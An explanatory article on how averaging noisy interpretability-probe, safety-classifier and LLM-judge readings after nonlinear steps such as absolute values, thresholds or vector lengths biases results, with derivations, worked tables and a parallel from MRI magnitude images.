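# Bias from averaging noisy interpretability and safety-classifier readings when the signal is weak

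## What do probes and safety classifiers measure, and why are their readings averaged?

Safety researchers score both the text that a language model writes and the activity inside the network while it runs. A single score of either kind is noisy, so they usually average many to reduce the random scatter. But scores often go through a nonlinear step before they are reported, such as squaring, computing a vector's length, taking a maximum or a ratio, converting to a probability, or applying a cut-off. The average can then converge on a wrong value, and collecting more data won't correct it. The error is often largest when the true effect is small.

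### The instruments and their numbers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network computes an activation for every token. This is a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, that later layers use. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to detect a property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the first surge in probing research to between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether activations carried information such as syntactic category or sentence length. Researchers have since turned more towards safety-related properties. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to flag requests for help with cyber attacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google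 now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

The simplest design is the linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation *x* by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, divides each activation by a typical length, then fits such a probe with the standard logistic loss. With that loss, the score *s* estimates the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability that the property is present. The sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2 means about 88%.

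Researchers can also get *w* without any training, by taking the average activation on one class of prompts and subtracting the average on another. The result is called a difference-in-means direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to test awareness, the degree to which a model's activations distinguish a test from real use. Scores along such a direction have no natural zero, so researchers can use them to compare how strongly two texts show a property, but must choose a threshold separately to classify a text as having the property or not.

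A safety classifier scores the text itself. Many are guard models, language models whose job is to label content as safe or unsafe. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes how a label becomes a number. The guard model assigns a raw score *z* to each possible first word of its reply, and the formula

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

turns the two relevant scores into a probability. The system flags the text if that probability reaches a threshold. Some guard models print only the label, and then all that remains is a yes or a no.

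A language-model judge is a general-purpose model given written instructions to grade something. Bajwa and Poesio had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade answers from 1 to 10 on how strongly each showed a behaviour. Other judges compare two answers and choose the better one.

A *reading* is a single measured number or vector, such as a probe's score on one token, a guard model's probability for one answer, or the activation for one prompt.

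### Where the noise comes from

The signal, μ, is the true value the researcher wants to estimate from a set of readings. The noise, σ, is the standard deviation of single readings around the signal, whatever its source. The signal-to-noise ratio of a single reading is μ/σ, and a signal counts as low when this ratio is about 1 or less.

It isn't obvious that these readings should be very noisy, because a forward pass, one run of an input through the network, is a fixed calculation. Its results vary mostly because of rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on probes for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters (learned weights), varying batch size and numerical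 precision. When the probes were applied to the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed between runs. By the twentieth generated token the figure was 2.8%, mainly because rounding had led the model to write different words. At that point, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the two runs had produced different tokens, compared with at most 0.15% where the logged tokens matched.

Most of the noise therefore comes from what researchers vary, or let vary, between readings, and little comes from arithmetic. The meaning of "repeated reading" depends on what varies.

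| What changes between readings | What stays fixed | What the average estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Model and instrument | The typical value for that kind of prompt |
| The token | Model, probe and text | The average score of that text |
| The sampled answer | Model, prompt and classifier | The expected score over all the answers the model might give |
| The judge call | The answer, the judge and its instructions | The judge's long-run grade for that answer |
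| The training seed | Training data and probe design | The score from a typical probe of that design |

Researchers often use few prompts, although they could write any number of them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its test-awareness direction from 16 pairs of prompts, and another 16 would presumably have given a somewhat different direction. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guard models' safety scores also fluctuate between paraphrases, more so in smaller models.

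Variation between tokens reflects real differences between the words rather than measurement error, so it is noise only relative to the text's average. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data, the median high-stakes example had 58 tokens for the probe to score, and the median deception example had six.

A model usually picks each next token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same opening words can therefore lead to a safe or an unsafe answer. *ProbGuard* (2026) defines risk as the probability that the continuation will be unsafe, and estimates it by sampling many continuations.

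Judges are language models, so they add randomness of their own even when the answer stays the same. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) ran a judge five times on each of 30 answers and found a typical standard deviation of 0.07 points at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. A linear probe on a fixed activation gives the same number every time. Setting the temperature to zero helps a judge but doesn't make it fully repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, re-ran four judges ten times at temperature zero, and the chance that two runs disagreed about a comparison ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. At temperature 1, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put the same comparisons to two judges 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the calls went against the majority verdict. (The two percentages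 count different things, so they don't compare directly. Yagubyan also chose answers of similar quality on purpose.)

Both studies found the instability concentrated in a minority of items. For Ayyagari's main judge on one benchmark, the verdict never changed in ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. On the rest, about two in five pairs of runs disagreed. These are plausibly close calls, which would mean that verdicts are noisiest where the difference between two answers is smallest, though Ayyagari notes that an ambiguous prompt could produce the same pattern.

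Training is the last source of variation. Two probes with the same design and data can end up with different weights if they are trained from different seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 seeds. Picking the seed that did best on validation data, instead of the median one, lowered test error by 0.008 on average. The gap between their best design and a plain linear probe was 0.039, so seeds mattered less than design, though individual seeds still varied a good deal.

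### What averaging removes

Suppose each reading equals the signal plus an error, the errors average out to zero in the long run, and no error carries any information about another. The mean of n such readings is μ plus the mean of the errors, so its expected value is exactly μ. Bias is the gap between an estimate's expected value and the true value, and here it is zero. Variance is the other half of the story: the average squared distance of an estimate from its own expected value, in other words its random scatter. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n errors has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard deviation of the mean is therefore

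$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging a hundred readings cuts the scatter of the mean to a tenth of the scatter of a single reading. If the signal is a tenth of the single-reading scatter, a researcher needs 400 readings to bring the scatter of the mean down to half the signal.

Safety work often depends on weak signals. A dangerous behaviour may appear in only one answer in a thousand, in which case a sample of a thousand independent answers has a 37% chance of containing no instance of it. Internal signs can also be faint. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that deception probes did no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy reached 70–80% above 7 billion parameters and passed 90% only on reasoning models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best test-awareness probe across 35 models had an AUROC of 0.86. AUROC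 is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.86 means their centres are only about 1.5 standard deviations apart. Differences between model versions can be smaller still. In Ayyagari's tests, two generations of Meta's Llama models won 39.6% and 39.3% of their comparisons against a fixed reference, and the main judge reversed their order in four of ten identical re-runs. Auditors can't ignore effects this small, because a hidden behaviour may leave only a faint trace.

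### What averaging leaves in place

The σ/√n rule depends on independence, and readings that share a source of error are not independent. Every row of the table above holds something fixed, and a mistake in the fixed part enters every reading. Tokens in one text share their context. Fifty calls to one judge share that judge's habits. If a fraction ρ of the variance σ² comes from an error common to all n readings, the variance of their mean is

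$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

and only the second term shrinks. With σ = 1 and a tenth of the variance shared, 100 readings leave a scatter of 0.33 instead of 0.10, and no number of readings brings it below 0.32.

Whether a shared error counts as variance or bias depends on what would change if someone repeated the study. If a laboratory trains one probe from one seed and runs it on ten thousand texts, all ten thousand scores share that seed's error. Across many laboratories using different seeds, such errors would vary and could cancel. Other errors would remain however often the same method was repeated. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested standard test-awareness probes on prompts with a benchmark's layout but ordinary content, and the probes classified more than 94% of them as tests because they were responding to format. Averaging their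 scores over a million such prompts would give a very precise wrong answer. Likewise, on 21 of 29 questions, the majority verdict from one of Yagubyan's two judges went to whichever answer came first, and more calls with the answers in the same order would not correct that.

In Ayyagari's data, it also matters which source of noise a researcher averages over. When ten models were ranked on one benchmark, six of the nine pairs of neighbours were statistically indistinguishable for the main judge. Six pairs were still indistinguishable in a simulation of a perfectly repeatable judge, which resampled the prompts from the recorded verdicts. The limit came from the finite set of prompts, so more judge calls on the same prompts would have done little to improve the ranking.

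Even when readings are independent and unbiased, averaging them can mislead if the researcher drops their signs first. Suppose the true signal is zero and each reading is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average of a thousand readings will usually be close to 0, which is correct. But if the researcher wants to know how large the effect is and averages the sizes of the readings instead, the result is exactly 1. This is a noise floor, the value a statistic takes from noise alone when the true effect is zero.

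The example is an instance of a general rule called Jensen's inequality. If the graph of a function curves upward, the average of the function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average. The inequality is reversed for a graph that curves downward, and the two are equal for a straight line. The absolute value function has a V-shaped graph, which counts as curving upward, so noise can only push the average absolute value up. A linear probe's weighted sum and the mean over tokens are both straight-line operations, so neither introduces bias. The sigmoid curves upward below a score of 0 and downward above it, so the direction of its error depends on where the readings lie.

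The error also depends on the order of the steps. If we average the readings and then take the magnitude, the error shrinks as the number of readings grows, because the average approaches the signal. Averaging the magnitudes of the individual readings instead leaves an error that more readings don't remove.

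## When does an average of noisy readings give the wrong answer, and by how much?

If the true signal is 0 and the readings are +1 and −1, averaging their absolute values gives 1, because the nonlinear step, taking the absolute value, comes before the averaging. A researcher can usually work out the size of such an error, which depends on how sharply the nonlinear function curves and how much its input varies (Kirchner, 1995).

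### The error for a smooth curve

Call the nonlinear step f, and write a reading as x = μ + ε, where the error ε has an average of zero and a variance of σ². A Taylor expansion approximates a curve by its slope and curvature at one point. Around μ it gives

$$f(\mu+\varepsilon) \approx f(\mu) + f'(\mu)\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\mu)\,\varepsilon^2$$

where f′ is the slope and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Now average both sides over the errors. The middle term vanishes because positive and negative errors cancel. The last term stays, because ε² is never negative and its average is σ². The expected value of a transformed reading is therefore

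$$E[f(x)] \approx f(\mu) + \frac{f''(\mu)\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

If a researcher transforms each reading and then averages the results, the bias does not depend on the number of readings, n. The average of a million transformed readings has the same expected value as a single one.

If the researcher averages first, f receives a single number whose error has variance σ²/n. The same steps then give a bias of

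$$\frac{f''(\mu)\,\sigma^2}{2n}$$

which shrinks as readings accumulate.

For the square, f″ is always 2 and the expansion is exact. Squaring each reading and then averaging gives μ² + σ² on average, while averaging first and then squaring gives μ² + σ²/n. If μ and σ are both 1, the correct answer is μ² = 1. With 100 independent readings and normally distributed noise, squaring first gives 2.00 on average, with a standard error of about 0.24, and averaging first gives 1.01, with a standard error of about 0.20. The two procedures look about equally precise, but the first is off by about four times its standard error. More readings make this worse in one respect, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same.

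The bias has the same sign as f″, by Jensen's inequality, so noise raises the average of a square and lowers the average of a logarithm or a square root. In a biological example from *Performance in a variable world*, an organism spends half of each day at 21°C and half at 31°C, and its performance is a concave function of temperature over that range. Its average performance is therefore lower than its performance at the average temperature, 26°C. For a ratio, the direction of the bias depends on where the noise enters. Taking the maximum of several readings with the same true value always biases the result upward.

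### Which order is right?

The organism's temperature actually changes, so its average performance is a real quantity, and the correct way to calculate it is to transform each temperature before averaging. Plugging 26°C into the curve would give the wrong answer. When repeated readings of one fixed quantity vary, the variation comes from the measurement, so a researcher who wants f(μ) should average the readings before transforming them.

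Metrologists have also had trouble deciding whether to average before or after applying a formula. Their standard guide to measurement uncertainty normally averages the inputs first, but a note in it suggests that averaging the separately calculated results "may be preferable" when the formula is nonlinear. A document from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) discusses that note and an amendment meant to resolve an inconsistency in how the guide handles such cases. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), a committee draft of the amendment, adds a further note for significantly nonlinear formulas. For repeated readings of a fixed quantity, the derivation above favours averaging first, at least when f is smooth.

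Readings from language models often vary between prompts partly because of irrelevant wording and partly because the property really is stronger in some prompts than in others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows how much it can matter on real models whether lengths are measured before or after averaging. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and in this work it is the average of many activation differences. The individual differences had similar lengths across datasets, but the lengths of their averages varied widely because differences pointing in different directions cancelled. Dividing the individual lengths by the length of the average visibly separated the datasets by how well steering worked on them. Reporting only the average of the lengths would have hidden this separation.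 The cancelled part may not be measurement error, however, since the examples in a dataset may truly differ in which direction corresponds to the behaviour.

Signed averaging can also hide an effect whose sign varies. If a change to a model raises a probe's score by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the signed average is zero even though the score changed on every prompt. A researcher who wants the typical size of the change has a reason to average magnitudes instead, but then needs to know how large that average would be from noise alone.

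### When the approximation fails

The expansion uses the shape of the curve at a single point, so it can be badly wrong if the readings spread into a part of the curve with a different shape.

The clearest case is the absolute value, whose graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink, so f″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. For a signal of 0.5 with σ = 1, the formula gives a bias of zero, but the actual bias with bell-curve noise is 0.40. The difference comes from the many readings that fall on the far side of the kink, which the expansion leaves out.

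Averaging first still helps at a kink, but less than on a smooth curve. When the true signal is zero, the expected absolute value of the mean of n readings is about 0.80σ/√n, so a hundred readings cut the error to a tenth of its original size, compared with a hundredth on a smooth curve.

A hard threshold is worse because more readings don't always make a yes-or-no verdict more reliable. If the true signal lies exactly on the cut-off, the mean falls above it half the time and below it half the time, however many readings are averaged. This problem nearly disappears once the signal is several times σ/√n away from the cut-off, so a borderline case may need far more readings than a clear one.

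The formula can also fail on a smooth curve if σ is large compared with the distance over which the curve bends. For example, the exponential function turns log-odds into odds, so a true log-odds of 0 gives odds of 1. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the average of the transformed readings is 1.13, and the second-order formula also gives 1.13. At σ = 1 the exact average is 1.65 and the formula gives 1.50. At σ = 2 they are 7.39 and 3.00, so the formula is useful only for the direction of the error. Skewed noise adds another term, which depends on the third derivative of f.

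### Exact response curves

A response curve gives the expected value of the reported average for each value of the true signal. With bell-curve noise, the response curve has a short, exact formula for several common functions.

For the square, the response curve is μ² + σ² for noise of any shape with variance σ².

The absolute value folds the negative half of the bell curve over onto the positive half, and statisticians call the result a folded normal distribution. Tsagris, Beneki and Hassani (2014), in *On the Folded Normal Distribution*, give a formula for its mean that simplifies to

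$$E|x| = 2\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - 1\right]$$

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from it falls below z. At zero signal the second term drops out and the first is about 0.80σ.

The rectifier, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its output is half the sum of a number and its absolute value, so its response curve is halfway between μ and the curve for the absolute value.

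The rectifier and a close relative appear in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. For each feature, the autoencoder computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, called the pre-activation, then applies a function that should set this sum to zero if the feature is absent.

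Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use a toy model to explain why a plain rectifier does this badly. When a feature is absent, its pre-activation is low but not always negative, so some false positives get through. Shifting all the pre-activations down removes these false positives but also makes every real activation too small. Their alternative, JumpReLU, sets pre-activations below a positive threshold θ to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, use JumpReLU with a separate learned threshold for each feature in autoencoders trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

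If a pre-activation is a signal plus bell-curve noise, the average JumpReLU output is

$$\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\theta}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\theta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Setting θ to zero turns this into the curve for the rectifier.

The table gives the four curves for σ = 1, with the noise-free value in brackets. These values are calculated rather than measured on a model.

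| True signal μ | Average square | Average absolute value | Average after a rectifier | Average after a cut-off at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (0) | 0.80 (0) | 0.40 (0) | 0.05 (0) |
| 0.5 | 1.25 (0.25) | 0.90 (0.5) | 0.70 (0.5) | 0.16 (0) |
| 1 | 2.00 (1) | 1.17 (1) | 1.08 (1) | 0.40 (0) |
| 2 | 5.00 (4) | 2.02 (2) | 2.01 (2) | 1.40 (0) |
| 3 | 10.00 (9) | 3.00 (3) | 3.00 (3) | 2.77 (3) |

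For another noise level σ, you can divide the signal and the cut-off by σ, find the value for those inputs, and multiply it by σ (or by σ² for the square).

The error in the average absolute value shrinks quickly as the signal grows, and is below 1% by a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. The average square is always too high by σ², so its relative error also shrinks as the signal grows. When there is no signal, the rectifier's average is half that of the absolute value.

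The direction of the error in the last column depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. A true pre-activation of 0.5 is below the cut-off, so the noise-free output is 0 and the average of 0.16 is too high. As an estimate of the pre-activation itself, 0.16 is too low by about two thirds. At a pre-activation of 3, the average is too low as an estimate of either quantity, because some readings fall below the cut-off and count as zero.

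The cut-off lowers the floor from the rectifier's 0.40 to 0.05, as intended, but it suppresses weak signals. It also makes features hard to compare, because each feature in the autoencoders that He and colleagues trained has its own cut-off. A signal of 0.5 averages 0.16 with a cut-off at 2 and 0.51 with a cut-off at 1.

He et al. looked for features linked to refusals by measuring how often each feature was active on the tokens of a refusal and how strong it was when active. In the bell-curve model, a weak signal changes the frequency much more than the strength. With a cut-off at 2, a feature is active on 2% of readings when the signal is 0, 7% when it is 0.5 and 16% when it is 1. Its average strength when active is 2.37, 2.44 and 2.53 respectively. The strength barely changes because only readings above the cut-off enter the average, and most of those are just above it. Frequency would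 therefore carry nearly all the information about a weak signal. Real pre-activations may not follow a single bell curve, however. If a feature is plainly present on some tokens and absent on the rest, its strength when active could be much more informative than the model suggests.

### A floor at zero signal

Every entry in the first row of the table is a noise floor, so a positive average magnitude is not evidence of an effect, even if its confidence interval is narrow and excludes zero. With 10,000 readings and no signal, the average absolute value would be 0.80 with a standard error of 0.006, which would be extremely significant in a routine test against zero. Researchers need to compare the average with the noise floor instead, which requires knowing σ or measuring the floor on data with no effect.

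Averaging the readings before taking the absolute value makes the floor much lower, but doesn't remove it. When σ = 1, the absolute value of the mean of 100 readings is still 0.08 on average with no signal present. That may be negligible next to a signal of 1, but it is most of what a researcher would measure if the true signal were 0.05.

### A steady rise that looks like a sudden onset

The response curves of the square and the absolute value are flat at zero. A slope of 1 would mean the reported average rises as fast as the signal. For the absolute value, the slope is 2Φ(μ/σ) − 1, which is 0 when there is no signal and 0.38, 0.68 and 0.95 at signal-to-noise ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2.

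Suppose an auditor examines five checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, and a signal rises evenly across them from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5. With σ = 1, the average absolute values are 0.80, 0.90, 1.17, 1.56 and 2.02, so the average rises by 0.10 over the first step but by 0.46 over the last. If each average comes from 25 readings, its standard error at the first checkpoint is about 0.12, and the first increase would be hard to tell from chance. The auditor might well conclude that the property was absent at first and emerged partway through training, whereas the signed averages would have shown a steady rise from the start.

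A hard threshold distorts the average more than the rectifier does. When the signal triples from 1 to 3, the average reading after a cut-off at 2 grows almost sevenfold, from 0.40 to 2.77. With the rectifier, the average rises about half as fast as the signal near zero, so a rise there looks slower than it is but is still visible.

Looking at individual magnitudes helps only a little. Tsagris and colleagues found numerically that the most common value of a folded normal variable is zero whenever μ is smaller than σ. A histogram of magnitudes from a weak signal therefore peaks at zero, as a histogram of pure noise does, and the only difference is that it is somewhat wider.

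Because the curve is flat near zero, detecting a weak signal from absolute values also takes far more readings. If the signal μ is 0.1σ, 400 readings reduce the scatter of the signed mean to half the signal. For a signal this weak, the average absolute value rises above its floor by only about 0.40μ²/σ, or 0.004σ here. Reducing its scatter to half that rise takes about 91,000 readings, and the researcher would also have to know the floor to within a fraction of 0.004σ. Taking the absolute value discards each reading's sign, which holds most of the information when the signal is weak.

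A sudden onset can be real. To check, a researcher can plot the signed average over the same checkpoints, or calculate how the response curve would change a signal that grows linearly. If the signed average also jumps, taking the absolute value didn't cause the jump.

### False differences from unequal noise

The floor rises with σ, so two groups with the same signal can have different averages because one is noisier. If neither group has any signal, and σ is 1 in one and 1.5 in the other, their average absolute values are 0.80 and 1.20. With 100 readings in each group, this gap of 0.40 is nearly four times its standard error, so it would be significant in an ordinary test. The average magnitudes do differ, but because of the noise and not because of a difference in signal.

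When groups have unequal noise, averaging absolute values can rank them in the wrong order. A group with a real signal of 0.5 and σ = 1 averages 0.90, while a group with no signal and σ = 1.5 averages 1.20. Squaring the readings makes the problem worse because the average with no signal is then σ², which is 1.00 for σ = 1 and 2.25 for σ = 1.5.

Noise levels differ between the things safety researchers compare. For example, the judge that graded each answer five times had a typical standard deviation of 0.59 points at temperature 0.5 and 1.01 at temperature 1. If a researcher graded each answer twice and the judge's errors followed a bell curve, the average absolute difference between the two grades would be 0.67 points at the lower temperature and 1.14 at the higher one, even if the answers stayed the same. Someone comparing two versions of a model, with the judge at a different temperature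 for each, could mistake this increase for a difference in how consistently the versions behave. The scores of small guard models also vary more between paraphrases than those of large ones, so comparing models of different sizes carries the same risk.

Different numbers of readings have this effect even when single readings are equally noisy. The training examples in Bajwa and Poesio's study had a median of 58 tokens for high-stakes situations and 6 for deception. Averaging independent token scores with σ = 1 within each text, then taking the absolute value, would give a floor of 0.10 for a 58-token text and 0.33 for a 6-token text. Tokens in the same text aren't independent, so the real floors would probably be higher, but the short texts would still tend to look more extreme than the long ones just because of their length.

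Signed averages avoid all of this. A noisier group gives a less certain mean, but unequal noise does not shift its expected value.

### The same problem in medical imaging

Researchers in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) encountered this bias decades ago. A scanner measures the signal at each point of an image as two signed components, *a* and *b*, each with its own noise. The image usually shows only the magnitude, √(a² + b²). Where there is no signal, both components scatter around zero, but the magnitude is positive unless both are exactly zero. The average magnitude is therefore also positive, so averaging does not make the empty region black.

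If both components have bell-curve noise with the same σ, the magnitude follows a Rice distribution, named after Stephen O. Rice, who analysed random noise in the 1940s. It extends the folded normal from one component to two. Wink and Roerdink, in *BOLD Noise Assumptions in fMRI*, give its mean for a true magnitude A as

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-z^2/4}\left[\left(1+\frac{z^2}{2}\right)I_0\!\left(\frac{z^2}{4}\right)+\frac{z^2}{2}\,I_1\!\left(\frac{z^2}{4}\right)\right]$$

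where z = A/σ, and I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, which any statistics package can evaluate. With σ = 1, true magnitudes of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 average 1.25, 1.33, 1.55 and 2.27. The curve has the same shape as the one for the absolute value, with a higher floor. At high signal-to-noise ratios the mean approaches A, which is why the bias does little harm in the bright parts of an image.

According to Tisdall, Lockhart and Atkins (2011), Henkelman was the first to try to correct the bias. Bernstein and colleagues later recognised that the magnitudes follow a Rice distribution, and proposed that correcting the bias would improve image contrast and make features easier to detect. The bias raises the readings in dark regions, which narrows the gap between a faint structure and an empty background, so it does most harm to the faintest structures.

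If the scanner's signed components are available, averaging them before taking the magnitude removes most of the bias. With 100 repeated scans and σ = 1, averaging the magnitude images leaves a floor of 1.25, while averaging the components first lowers it to 0.125. This works only if the components mean the same thing in every scan. If the balance between *a* and *b* drifts from one scan to the next, a real signal partly cancels, as the activation differences did in the steering datasets.

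A researcher who has only the magnitudes can still correct the bias if σ is known. The average squared magnitude is A² + 2σ², so subtracting 2σ² gives an unbiased estimate of A². For weak signals this estimate is often negative, which leaves no real square root to report as the magnitude. Setting negative estimates to zero would restore some of the upward bias. *Noisy magnitude MR signals* proposes a scheme for removing the bias from magnitudes, partly because many of the models that analysts fit to them assume bell-curve noise.

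A researcher who doesn't know σ can try to infer the signal from the ratio of the average magnitude to the standard deviation of the magnitudes. This ratio is 1.91 for pure noise and 1.92 when the true magnitude is half of σ. Telling them apart would take an enormous number of readings, so the correction works least well for weak signals, which have the largest bias.

MRI combines only two components, whereas an activation has thousands, and each adds noise to the squared length. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) calculates this effect for difference-in-means directions computed from half of a dataset. If the true direction has length δ and the dataset has n examples per class, the expected squared length of the computed direction is δ² + 4dσ²/n, where d is the number of components and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each. With δ = σ, d = 4,000 and n = 1,000, the noise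 term is 16 times the signal term.

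## How does noise change the length and direction of an averaged activation difference?

To compute a difference-in-means direction, a researcher picks a layer and a token and subtracts one average activation from another, so the noise of both averages enters the result:

$$\hat r = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

Here $\bar h^{+}$ is the average over the n₊ prompts with the property, $\bar h^{-}$ is the average over the n₋ prompts without it, and the hat marks an estimate. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference as a widely used estimator of steering directions. The sets can be small; for example, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used 50 synthetic examples of each kind.

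To use r̂ as a linear probe, a researcher takes its dot product with an activation, which is the sum of the activation's entries weighted by the entries of r̂. To steer a model, the researcher adds αr̂ to its activations, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the part of each activation that lies along r̂. Some researchers also interpret the length of r̂. *FairSteer* (2025), which describes a method for reducing social bias in a model's answers, interprets the length as the average distance between biased and unbiased activations.

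Noise makes the length of an averaged activation difference too large on average, and it makes two independent estimates of the same direction look too different. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two directions by their cosine, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

### Why the length comes out too large

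Suppose each of the d components of an activation has zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ, independent from prompt to prompt. The average over n₊ prompts then has variance σ²/n₊ in each component, and the difference r̂ between the averages over n₊ and n₋ prompts has variance σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). Because the noise has mean zero, every component of r̂ is correct on average.

The bias appears when we square the components to find the length. Each square is too high by its variance on average, so adding up all d components gives

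$$E\|\hat r\|^2 = \delta^2 + d\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

where δ is the length of the true difference. If some components are noisier than others, the sum of their variances replaces dσ². If the prompts come in matched pairs, the researcher should use the variance of the differences within pairs, which may be much smaller because the shared wording cancels.

Even when there is no true difference between two sets of n prompts, noise gives the averaged difference a length of about σ√(2d/n), where d is the number of activation components and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each component. With 50 prompts in each set and 4,096 components, that length is about 12.8σ.

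Pranav Varshney's *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* simulates the effect with 2,048 components and 256 prompts per class. It expresses the separation between the classes as ρ = δ/σ, the true length divided by the noise in one component. A true separation of 3.0 was measured as 5.00, and one of 0.5 as 4.03. Both results match the formula, because the noise adds 2d/n = 16 to ρ², giving √(9 + 16) = 5.00 and √(0.25 + 16) = 4.03. A sixfold difference in the true separation therefore changed the measured separation by only about a quarter.

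A separation of 3 is spread over 2,048 components, which leaves a weak signal of about 0.07σ in each. The length is computed from the sum of all 2,048 squared components.

Adding prompts reduces the error in the uncorrected length slowly. A researcher would need about 78,000 prompts per class to bring that length within 10% of a true separation of 0.5.

### Subtracting the noise

As with MRI magnitudes, a researcher who can estimate σ can subtract the noise term:

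$$\hat\delta^2 = \|\hat r\|^2 - d\hat\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

The scatter of activations within each class gives the noise estimate σ̂. In Varshney's simulation, this correction lowered the reading of 5.00 to 2.99 and the reading of 4.03 to 0.44.

The remaining error at a separation of 0.5 comes from converting the squared length back into a length. The corrected square averages 0.25 and, by a bell-curve calculation, has a standard deviation of about 0.51, so it often falls below zero. In 31% of 300 simulated runs, the estimate was negative and Varshney set it to zero.

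This clamping brings back some upward bias, because it removes the negative errors that would have balanced the positive ones. In the bell-curve calculation, it raises the average squared length from 0.25 to about 0.35. The reported length is still too low, because noise also lowers the average of a square root, and at a separation of 0.5 that effect is larger.

When averaging over several layers or datasets, one can avoid both problems by averaging the squared estimates, including the negative ones, and taking the square root only at the end. A negative estimate means that the measured squared length was below what noise alone produces on average. If a study sets negative estimates to zero, readers need to know how often.

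The correction removes bias but not scatter, and reducing scatter still takes more data. At a separation of 0.5, about 1,100 prompts per class would reduce the standard deviation of the corrected squared length to half the true squared length, and only about 2% of estimates would be negative. With that many prompts, the uncorrected length would still be about 2.0, four times the true length.

A researcher can also estimate the squared length without knowing σ by splitting the prompts into two halves, computing a direction from each, and taking the dot product of the two. The halves have independent errors, so the products of those errors average to zero and the expected result is exactly δ². Cross-validated distances between representations use the same idea.

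### What the noise does to probes and steering

Since r̂ is correct on average, one might expect the extra length to be harmless. Whether it is depends on what the researcher does next. In high dimensions the error is almost perpendicular to the true difference, so r̂ consists of roughly the right push plus a random push sideways. The cosine between r̂ and the true direction is about

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d\sigma^2/n}}$$

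In the setting that Varshney simulated, this is 0.60 for a separation of 3 and 0.12 for a separation of 0.5. (These figures and the others in this part are calculations for noise of equal size in every component, and real activations will depart from them.)

Steering with r̂ at its original length shifts the activations along the true direction by the right amount on average, but also moves them a long way perpendicular to it. If the researcher first rescales r̂ to a fixed length, the shift along the true direction shrinks to 60% or 12% of the intended size. Someone could then conclude that a behaviour is hard to steer, even though the vector was mostly noise.

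Noise weakens ablation more, because removing the part of an activation along r̂ removes only a fraction of the difference between the classes, equal to the squared cosine between r̂ and the true direction. That fraction is 36% at a separation of 3 and under 2% at 0.5. A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the direction, unless the researcher has shown that the estimate is stable.

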